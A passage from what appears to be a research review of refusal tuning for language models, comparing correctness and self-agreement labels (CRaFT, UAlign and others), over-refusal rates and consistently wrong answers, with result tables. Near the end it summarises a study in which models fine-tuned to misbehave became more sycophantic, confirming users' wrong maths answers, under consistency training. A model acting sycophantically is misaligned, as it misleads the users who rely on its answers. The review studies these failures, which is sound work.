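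The models were LLaMA2-7B-Chat and LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. The out-of-domain test was ARC-Challenge for models trained on MMLU and NQ for models trained on TriviaQA. Each cell gives the percentages of questions answered right and wrong, and cells for results after training also give the score.

| Test set | Model | Before training | Correctness only | Correctness and certainty | Full CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
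| MMLU | LLaMA2 | 45.6 / 52.8 | 44.5 / 39.6 / 11.3 | 39.7 / 31.0 / 13.0 | 43.9 / 36.4 / 12.5 |
| MMLU | LLaMA3 | 66.8 / 33.1 | 63.9 / 21.6 / 20.4 | 57.5 / 15.3 / 27.2 | 53.3 / 9.6 / 34.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | LLaMA2 | 53.9 / 46.0 | 55.8 / 38.1 / 11.1 | 51.4 / 32.3 / 13.5 | 54.7 / 35.9 / 12.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | LLaMA3 | 80.6 / 19.5 | 79.4 / 16.2 / 12.2 | 75.8 / 14.9 / 13.9 | 74.1 / 12.7 / 21.4 |
| TriviaQA | LLaMA2 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 41.3 / 18.3 / 19.7 | 45.2 / 20.5 / 21.1 | 38.5 / 12.9 / 23.3 |
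| TriviaQA | LLaMA3 | 66.8 / 33.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 / 18.8 | 49.1 / 18.0 / 12.8 | 43.5 / 10.9 / 21.5 |
| NQ | LLaMA2 | 29.3 / 70.7 | 16.2 / 27.6 / 4.7 | 21.2 / 38.8 / 5.2 | 15.8 / 22.4 / 6.5 |
| NQ | LLaMA3 | 40.3 / 59.7 | 17.2 / 25.6 / −0.1 | 22.3 / 41.6 / −5.8 | 19.0 / 27.5 / 0.4 |

CRaFT's largest gain was with LLaMA3 on MMLU. Correctness labels reduced the model's share of right answers by 3 points, and CRaFT reduced it by more than 13. Coverage fell from 86% with correctness labels to 63% with CRaFT, while accuracy on answered questions rose from 75% to 85%. The higher accuracy may well be worth the lost right answers, but this isn't a reduction in over-refusal. CRaFT gave more right answers than correctness labels alone only with LLaMA3 on NQ.

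Adding certainty without the rehearsal step recovered right answers on open questions, by 4 to 5 points in each of the four tests, but it also added wrong answers. With LLaMA3 on NQ, right answers rose by 5 points and wrong answers by 16, so the extra answers were less accurate than the untrained model's. LLaMA3's score fell on both open datasets, although Zhu and colleagues describe the gains from certainty as general.

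The rehearsal step without certainty beat correctness labels in six of the eight tests, but the number of right answers fell in all eight. If outdated refusal labels were a major cause of over-refusal, removing them should have increased the number of right answers. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing those labels, because the developer replaced the dropped questions with others and the share of refusals stayed at 80%.

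The size of the MMLU gain is also uncertain, because the main results use 1,000 rehearsal questions, the best of the four settings tested. With 200, 500 or 1,629 questions, CRaFT's score with LLaMA3 was between 27.7 and 31.2, still above the 20.4 from correctness labels. On NQ, the untrained LLaMA3 scored 5.0 when told it could say "I don't know", better than any of the trained versions.

### Over-refusal in later work

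Fine-tuning can also reduce a model's right answers by making it answer less accurately, rather than by making it refuse more. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA3 on TriviaQA with no refusals in the training data, its right answers on TriviaQA fell from 66.8% to 55.0%, and its wrong answers rose.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, repeated the open-question tests with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. With LoRA, models trained on either kind of label refused far less. On TriviaQA, CRaFT's coverage with LLaMA3 rose from 54% to 86%. Right answers rose from 43.5% to 57.8%, but wrong answers also rose, from 10.9% to 27.7%. CRaFT still beat correctness labels in all four tests, though its score on TriviaQA with LLaMA3 was only 2.0. Changing the training method affected coverage much more than changing the labels did. With correctness labels, LLaMA3 refused none of the NQ questions,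 yet its share of right answers still fell by 15 points, so over-refusal caused none of that loss.

The study also measured how strongly each refusal example pushes a model towards refusing other questions. Examples with a strong effect on questions the model should refuse also had a strong effect on those it should answer, with a correlation of 0.886 on MMLU. The study concluded that selecting examples carefully can reduce over-refusal but not eliminate it.

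One of the study's experiments raises doubt about how much certainty contributes to CRaFT. The study applied its own method to LLaMA3 on MMLU, choosing the answer examples either at random or by highest correctness. The score was 20.0 with random examples and 36.4 with the most correct ones. On multiple-choice questions, correctness and certainty overlap heavily, because a high probability on the right letter implies high certainty. CRaFT's gain on MMLU may therefore come more from leaving out borderline questions than from adding certainty as a second signal.

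Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, combined CRaFT with safety training so that Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B would refuse both unknown and harmful questions. Applying CRaFT before safety training preserved general ability and correct answers. Applying it afterward substantially reduced both, which they attribute to the combined training suppressing responses in general. This could matter to developers because many chat models have already had safety training. However, the study did not test correctness labels alone.

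### Lucky guesses

Lucky guesses get into the "answer" group most easily on multiple-choice questions. In the original R-Tuning experiments, LLaMA-13B got 41.4% of in-domain MMLU questions right. If it either knew the answer or picked one of four options at random, it knew about 22% and guessed another 20% correctly, so nearly half of its "answer" labels would have come from lucky guesses. The same calculation for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, which got 66.8% right, gives about one in six "answer" labels.

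Averaging correctness over several samples can fix much of this, depending on the rule that turns the average into a label. The table gives the chance that a question gets an "answer" label under three rules.

| Chance that any one answer is right | One answer, right | At least five of ten right | At least one of ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.2% | 65% |
| 30% | 30% | 15% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | 99.9% |
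| 70% | 70% | 95% | Almost 100% |

The five-of-ten rule removes most lucky guesses and unlucky slips. The one-of-ten rule, which UAlign uses, counts far more lucky guesses as knowledge than checking a single answer does. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3-8B got wrong 24% of the TriviaQA questions and 50% of the NQ questions that Xue and colleagues counted as known under this rule.

Drawing the extra samples can add little time when answers are short. On four A100 GPUs, Xue and colleagues needed 18 minutes to sample one answer to each of 10,000 questions with Llama-3-8B, and 25 minutes to sample ten answers to each. UAlign's results improved as the number of samples rose from one to ten, with smaller gains towards the end.

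Repeatedly sampling one wording of a question can miss knowledge that a model shows only under other wordings. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested each factual claim in a set of training responses by asking the model five different questions and sampling two answers to each. They treated a claim as known if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one, and they removed unknown claims from the training text. When they asked Qwen3-4B for 500 biographies, this training raised the share of supported claims from 36% with ordinary fine-tuning to 56%, but it also raised refusals from 4 to 252 and cut the number of supported claims by about half. Most refusals concerned people about whom the ordinarily fine-tuned model had hallucinated, but on a second test the new model also refused some questions about well-known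 subjects.

### Errors in references and checkers

Averaging can't correct for a wrong reference answer, because every correct sample will fail the check. Outdated and incomplete answers have the same effect. Xue and colleagues print ten TriviaQA examples, including "Atina, Greece" as the site of the 2004 Olympics, "Tutanhamon" as the king whose tomb was found in 1922, and "'Ala' ad Din" as a Disney film. A strict checker would reject "Athens" every time unless the dataset also lists the usual spellings.

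Xue and colleagues took 20 correct answers that exact matching had rejected and tried looser rules on them.

| Rule for accepting an answer | Correct answers still rejected, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 20 |
| Answer appears within the reference | 16 |
| Reference appears within the answer | 6 |
| Either appears within the other | 2 |

This doesn't give an overall error rate, because they chose only answers that exact matching had misgraded. They also didn't test how often the looser rules accept wrong answers, such as "York" for "New York". A judge model, like the 8B one in the 2024 comparison, should handle spelling better but also makes mistakes.

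Strict matching may have contributed to the over-refusal that CRaFT was designed to fix. Its labels for open questions require an exact match, but its tests accept any response that contains a recorded answer. With LLaMA3, 48% of the TriviaQA training questions scored below 0.5, while the untrained model got only 33% of the test questions wrong. Sampling at a high temperature explains some of the gap. The rest probably includes questions that the model could answer correctly, but not with an exact match.

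Measuring certainty can prevent a mistaken refusal label that averaging correctness over repeated answers can't. If a model answers "Athens" every time and the checker wrongly rejects it every time, CRaFT drops the question because the model's certainty is high. The method in *Purging the Gray Zone* keeps questions whose answers are all marked right or all marked wrong, so it would train the model to refuse this one. A self-agreement label would correctly mark the question for an answer.

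### Both signals as inputs in UAlign

UAlign uses self-agreement as information for the model, not as a label. Two small predictors learn to estimate, from the question alone, what share of ten sampled answers would be correct and the semantic entropy of those answers. A reward model learns to judge whether a proposed answer is correct, given the question and both estimates. Reinforcement learning then trains the main model, which also sees both estimates in its prompt. EliCal, by contrast, uses self-agreement and correctness one after the other.

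Xue and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, SciQ and NQ, and tested them out of domain on 1,025 questions from LSQA. Precision is the share of known questions answered correctly. Truthfulness is the share of all questions that are known and answered correctly or unknown and refused. Each cell gives precision, then truthfulness.

| Training | Llama, in-domain | Llama, out-of-domain | Mistral, in-domain | Mistral, out-of-domain |
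|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 64.0 / 39.5 | 71.5 / 52.2 | 59.5 / 36.3 | 64.7 / 44.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, neither signal | 68.0 / 41.7 | 72.2 / 48.4 | 68.1 / 39.5 | 74.5 / 49.7 |
| With semantic entropy | 67.5 / 41.0 | 74.3 / 52.1 | 65.5 / 38.8 | 73.2 / 47.1 |
| With averaged correctness | 70.2 / 44.3 | 76.1 / 54.4 | 68.4 / 40.6 | 75.3 / 50.2 |
| With both | 70.7 / 43.7 | 79.6 / 55.9 | 70.8 / 41.8 | 76.3 / 52.9 |

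Averaged correctness helped in every column, while semantic entropy alone helped only with Llama out-of-domain. Adding entropy to averaged correctness raised precision by 0.6 to 3.4 points, so agreement seems to provide some information that correctness doesn't. The reward models followed the same pattern. Averaged over the four test sets, the Llama reward model's accuracy at judging answers was 74.7% with neither signal, 74.6% with entropy, 78.8% with averaged correctness and 79.9% with both.

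Precision counts both refusals and wrong answers as failures, so it gives only an upper limit on over-refusal. With Llama in-domain, UAlign refused at most 29% of known questions and R-Tuning at most 36%. With an ordinary prompt that didn't invite refusals, Llama failed on 34%, presumably through wrong answers, so the true over-refusal rates could be much lower. Precision and truthfulness can't be combined to find the true rates, because some of the published figures conflict. On TriviaQA, the results for the ordinary prompt imply that 74% of questions were known. With its precision of 79.1%, UAlign would then have answered 58.8% of all questions correctly, but its truthfulness, which should be at least as high, is 57.0%.

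## Consistently wrong answers: what self-agreement labels miss

Self-agreement labels treat a consistently wrong answer like a right one. In published counts, such answers make up between 12% and 56% of a model's errors, depending on the model, the dataset and the definition. A model that learned its self-agreement labels perfectly would still give all of these wrong answers. Correctness labels can teach a model to refuse some of the questions it consistently gets wrong, but in the one study that seems to report on them separately, what the model learned hardly carried over to a second dataset.

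### Why a model repeats an error

A language model learns which answers tend to follow a question in its training text, so it will give a wrong answer a high probability if most of that text repeats a misconception or copies one source's mistake. It may also confuse a rare fact with a more common one. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026), for example, a model was asked what colour the Denver Broncos' uniforms were in Super Bowl 50. It answered orange in all nine samples, but the reference answer is white. The team usually plays in orange, so the model has probably learned the general association and not the exception.

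In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on questions about invented entities, so that earlier knowledge couldn't interfere, and replaced some of the right answers with wrong ones. When the wrong answers to a question were all the same, confident errors rose quickly as the share of wrong answers grew. When the wrong answers varied, confident errors rose more slowly and sometimes fell.

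Confident errors also appeared when every training answer was right. For each of these errors, the training set contained an average of 27 similar questions with identical answers, which may have interfered with learning the right answer. After Xu and colleagues removed similar questions and retrained the model, confident errors fell from 0.7% to 0.1% of all questions. Their filter, as described, would also have removed the misanswered questions, so this drop may exaggerate the effect of removing similar ones.

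Drawing more samples doesn't expose a consistent error. If a model gives the same wrong answer 99% of the time, ten samples will all agree in about 90% of cases. A hundred samples would probably include a different answer, but a 99–1 split has an entropy of only 0.06, the same as when the model gives a right answer 99% of the time.

Raising the temperature doesn't help much either, because right answers start to vary as well. When Li and colleagues raised it from 0.8 to 1.0 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the AUROC of semantic entropy barely changed on SQuAD and NQ, and on TriviaQA it fell from 0.778 to 0.753.

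### How common these errors are

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a "self-consistent error" strictly. The model's greedy answer, which it produces by choosing the most probable token at every step, must be wrong, and 15 more answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5 must all mean the same thing.

Nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters were tested on SciQ and TriviaQA. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of all errors in larger models. The counts appear only in charts, so exact percentages aren't available.

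Some of these consistent errors may be right answers marked wrong because the reference answer is faulty, but this probably isn't the main explanation. A better model should give the same right answers and be marked wrong too, yet Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The small overlap also suggests that most of these errors are specific to one model rather than misconceptions common on the web, though the larger model may simply have learned more of the right answers.

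Xu and colleagues used a looser definition. They measured how many of a model's samples matched its most common answer, and counted a wrong answer as high-agreement if this agreement was higher than the model's average on questions it got right. Across five models on TriviaQA and NQ, 16% to 56% of errors were high-agreement. Li and colleagues counted only errors that Llama-3-8B-Instruct repeated in identical words in ten samples. These made up about 12% of its errors on SQuAD, and including differently worded answers with the same meaning would raise that figure.

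A model can also be confidently wrong on a question it can answer correctly under another prompt. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly in one greedy answer and five samples, then asked them again in a new context, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Some answers became wrong, and in 10% to 40% of those cases the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers.

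The study deliberately leaves out questions to which the model never knew the answer, so this figure isn't a share of all errors, but it does show that agreement can depend on the prompt. A developer could catch some of these errors without reference answers by sampling under several wordings, as Becker and colleagues did when they checked factual claims. Other errors persist when the prompt changes. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, using token probability to measure certainty, 27% of the high-certainty errors found under at least one of two altered prompts appeared under both, compared with about 4% expected by chance.

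Simhi and colleagues also found that the certainty of these errors was similar in Gemma-2-27B and the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly higher in the larger model. Instruction tuning raised certainty more clearly. The most certain 20% or so of errors had a token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral-7B and at least 0.9 in its instruction-tuned version. Most of the recent refusal-tuning experiments start from instruction-tuned models.

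### A floor on the hallucination rate

Suppose a developer uses self-agreement to label 1,000 TriviaQA questions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with Xu and colleagues' threshold. The model gets 693 questions right and 288 wrong, and declines the other 19. Of the 288 wrong answers, 58 have agreement above the threshold, so their questions get the label "answer". The other 230 get the label "refuse".

If the model learned these labels perfectly and its answers stayed the same, it would still give 58 wrong answers, and its hallucination rate would fall from 28.8% to 5.8%. The table shows the same calculation for four models, per 1,000 questions.

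| Dataset | Model | Wrong before training | Wrong and labelled "answer" | Wrong and labelled "refuse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 288 | 58 | 230 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 174 | 92 | 82 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 398 | 128 | 270 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-72B | 247 | 104 | 143 |
| NQ | Llama-3.1-8B | 453 | 111 | 342 |
| NQ | Llama-3.3-70B | 391 | 220 | 171 |
| NQ | Qwen2.5-7B | 618 | 194 | 424 |
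| NQ | Qwen2.5-72B | 492 | 107 | 385 |

The larger Llama model makes fewer errors than the smaller one but has a higher floor on both datasets. On TriviaQA, perfectly learned labels would remove 80% of the smaller model's errors but only 47% of the larger model's. The two Llama models come from different releases, so size may not be the only reason for the difference. The larger Qwen model has a slightly lower floor than the smaller one on TriviaQA and a much lower one on NQ. Self-agreement labels may become less useful as models improve, but the evidence is mixed, and all these models date from 2024.

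The threshold in this example is fairly strict. It is the average agreement on right answers, so some right answers must fall below it. A developer could keep more of them by lowering the threshold, but that would raise the floor.

Even requiring unanimous answers would not filter out consistently wrong ones. In tests by Li and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got about 730 of every 1,000 SQuAD questions wrong. If it repeated 12% of those errors word for word in all ten samples, a rule requiring ten identical answers would still label about 88 wrong answers as ones the model should give.

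A real model won't learn its labels perfectly. It may refuse some consistently wrong questions because they resemble others that it answers inconsistently, and it will answer some questions that it should refuse. The hallucination rate after training could therefore be above or below the floor. Correctness labels have no such floor because they mark all 288 errors for refusal, but they help only if the model can learn to tell its consistent errors from its right answers.

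### Whether a model can recognise its consistent errors

Tan and colleagues tested this with four models on SciQ and TriviaQA. For each pair of model and dataset, they built one test set with self-consistent errors and another with the same number of errors that varied between samples. They then measured how well several methods separated the errors from right answers. The table shows each method's AUROC, averaged over the eight pairs.

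| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Correctness probe, same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Correctness probe, other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Self-consistent errors tended to have lower semantic entropy than right answers, so they looked more certain. This follows almost directly from the definition, because every self-consistent error had 15 matching samples and therefore entropy close to zero, while the samples for some right answers differed.

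A probe trained on correctness labels could often distinguish a self-consistent error from a right answer, which sampling could not do. The model's hidden states must contain some relevant information, and a correctness label can teach a model to use it. The probe's score dropped on questions from the other dataset, so part of what it learned was specific to the training data.

These probes also had an advantage over ordinary refusal tuning, because all the errors in their training data were self-consistent and the probes could learn to detect that kind specifically. In a normal training set, or among 1,000 checked answers, most errors vary between samples, and a model might learn mainly to recognise those.

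### Refusal tuning on consistently wrong questions

Xu and colleagues appear to have run the only refusal-tuning experiment that reports high-confidence errors separately. They trained models on 10,000 TriviaQA questions using correctness labels, replacing wrong answers with "I don't know", and varied the share of refusals from 10% to 90%. The table shows the results when half of the training examples were refusals. Each cell gives the percentage refused on TriviaQA, then on NQ, which was not in the training data.

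| Model | High-confidence errors | Other errors | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7 / 76.7 | 91.3 / 92.7 | 56.9 / 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.5 / 84.2 | 90.6 / 96.6 | 56.1 / 85.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.7 / 84.4 | 89.3 / 94.7 | 80.2 / 89.2 |

All three models refused high-confidence errors less often than other errors. On TriviaQA, Llama refused 73% of its high-confidence errors, but its overall refusal rate implies that it also refused between about 43% and 50% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. In the earlier example, these rates would leave about 16 of the 58 high-agreement errors and remove 300 to 350 of the 693 correct answers.

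When only 10% of the training examples were refusals, Llama refused 22% of the questions it had answered wrongly with high confidence and between 4% and 12% of the questions it had answered correctly. So correctness labels taught it something about its confident errors, not just to refuse more often.

The results on NQ are much weaker. Every model refused its high-confidence errors slightly less often than it refused questions in general, so refusing the same number of questions at random would have caught at least as many of these errors. This fits the drop in probe scores on unfamiliar datasets and the poor transfer that An and Xu found after training on ParaRel.

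Xu and colleagues sorted errors by confidence but don't state which measure of confidence they used for this test. If it was token probability, the confident errors would only partly overlap with the consistently wrong answers. No published study seems to have repeated the test with self-agreement labels, so it is still unknown how much the two kinds of label differ on these questions.

### Whether training makes the errors firmer

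When a model already gives a wrong answer 98% of the time, training it on that answer, as the semantic entropy recipe does, can't strengthen the error much. The training loss on an answer with probability 0.98 is already only −ln 0.98, or about 0.02.

Training can change the probability of a wrong answer more when the answer is common but not yet consistent. If the model gives a wrong answer with a probability of 0.7, the loss is 0.36. Some thresholds would accept seven matching answers out of ten, and training could then raise the probability to 0.95. A user who sees only the low-temperature response would notice no difference, but anyone who later sampled from the model to find its errors or relabel the questions would be more likely to miss this error.

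No published refusal-tuning study seems to have measured agreement on wrong answers before and after training. The closest evidence is in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), which covers a different kind of fault. Africa and Mani fine-tuned open models to misbehave in specific ways, then trained them on their own outputs with several methods that encourage consistency. Sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem, decreased in only 25% of 174 training runs, whereas other faults usually became less common.

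As a control, the study trained the model on a single greedy answer to each prompt, with no scoring or selection, and sycophancy fell by 0.7 percentage points. Sycophancy rose by 4.2 points when the training program chose the most probable of three answers, and by 7.8 points when the model revised a draft of its answer. Training on self-generated answers was therefore not enough to increase sycophancy, and the added selection and revision steps seem to have caused the increases.

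Refusal tuning with self-agreement labels resembles the control because its training targets are close to greedy answers. It also resembles the methods that made sycophancy worse, because agreement decides which targets the model trains on. One of those methods kept an answer only if the model gave a consistent answer in another format, such as after step-by-step reasoning, and that method's effect on sycophancy differed significantly from the control's.

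Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that is already stable and weakens behaviour that varies. If so, it could strengthen consistently wrong answers, which are stable by definition. But sycophancy is a general habit that many training examples can reinforce together, while most factual errors concern a single fact. The model faults studied were also artificial, and no model learned to refuse factual questions. Among Llama models, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions and close to zero in the instruction-tuned versions, which are more like the models in recent refusal-tuning studies.

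### Training for more varied answers

Li and colleagues tried to make consistent errors visible by training the model to vary its answers. They had a language model write paraphrases of the reference answer to each question. One method used ordinary fine-tuning on all the paraphrases. Another used DPO to train the model to prefer a list of varied answers to a list of near-identical ones.

The training is meant to make the model vary only the wording of right answers, but also the meaning of wrong ones. After training, the model gave several colours for the Broncos' uniforms, including crimson, deep blue, and black and gold. All were still wrong, but the entropy was now high. When asked what substance produces oxygen and hydrogen by electrolysis, the model still named water, in different words each time.

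Missed errors here are wrong answers whose entropy falls below a threshold, set so that 80% of right answers also fall below it. Fine-tuning on varied answers reduced the share of errors below the threshold from 33.7% to 19.0% on NQ and from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD. It also lowered the models' accuracy on TriviaQA by 3.5 to 8.5 percentage points. DPO left accuracy about the same or slightly higher. It also raised the AUROC of semantic entropy in eight of nine model-dataset combinations, with an average gain of 0.034 across all nine.

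These experiments tested error detection, not refusal tuning. A developer who wanted better labels for an existing model could train a copy to give varied answers, sample from the copy, and use its entropy to label questions for the original. Li and colleagues tested whether a tuned model's entropy could predict the untuned model's errors. It had a higher AUROC than the untuned model's own entropy in only four of nine combinations of model and dataset, including all three with Qwen, and a lower AUROC on every dataset with Llama, though they describe the signal as transferable. Training for varied answers may therefore work better when the developer also deploys the tuned model.

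Both methods need reference answers to create the training text. The DPO version used at most 1,000 examples, so it could still be practical for a developer with a small labelled set and many unlabelled questions. Starting from the model's own answers would avoid using references, but it would train the model on its mistakes.

### Checking answers with a second model

Consistent errors often differ between models, so a second model may help detect errors that repeated sampling can't. Tan and colleagues fed each answer to another model, trained a probe on that model's hidden states, and combined its score with the original probe's. For self-consistent errors, the average AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.86 on the same dataset and from 0.75 to 0.83 on the other.

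Even a smaller second model can help. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.879. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen as the second model, the best combination did not use the original model's probe at all. Much of the gain from a large second model may therefore come from its greater knowledge. Checking an answer takes one pass through the second model, but training the probes requires correctness labels.

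Comparing the models' answers with each other requires no reference answers. Xu and colleagues kept an answer only if enough of three other models gave the same one. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, as percentages of all questions. High-confidence errors are wrong answers with a high token probability.

| Other models that must agree | Right | Wrong | High-confidence errors |
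|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 28.8 | 7.3 |
| At least one | 58.8 | 12.0 | 4.3 |
| At least two | 47.2 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| All three | 31.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Requiring one other model to agree removed 41% of the high-confidence errors and about 65% of the other errors. It also discarded 15% of the right answers, because the other models didn't always know them. The check is less effective than the 9.6% overlap found by Tan and colleagues might suggest, because that figure counts only errors that the second model also makes consistently. Here, a single matching answer from any of three models lets an error through.

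A developer could use this check to label training data, marking a question for refusal whenever no other model gives the same answer. These labels would catch some consistent errors that self-agreement misses, and the developer would need the other models only during labelling. None of these studies trained a model on such labels, so it isn't clear whether a model could learn to predict another model's disagreement from the question alone.

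Retrieved documents are another outside check that doesn't require reference answers. When Xu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 20 relevant passages for each TriviaQA question, its wrong answers fell from 28.8% to 9.5% of all questions. High-confidence errors fell about as much as other errors, by 65% compared with 68%.
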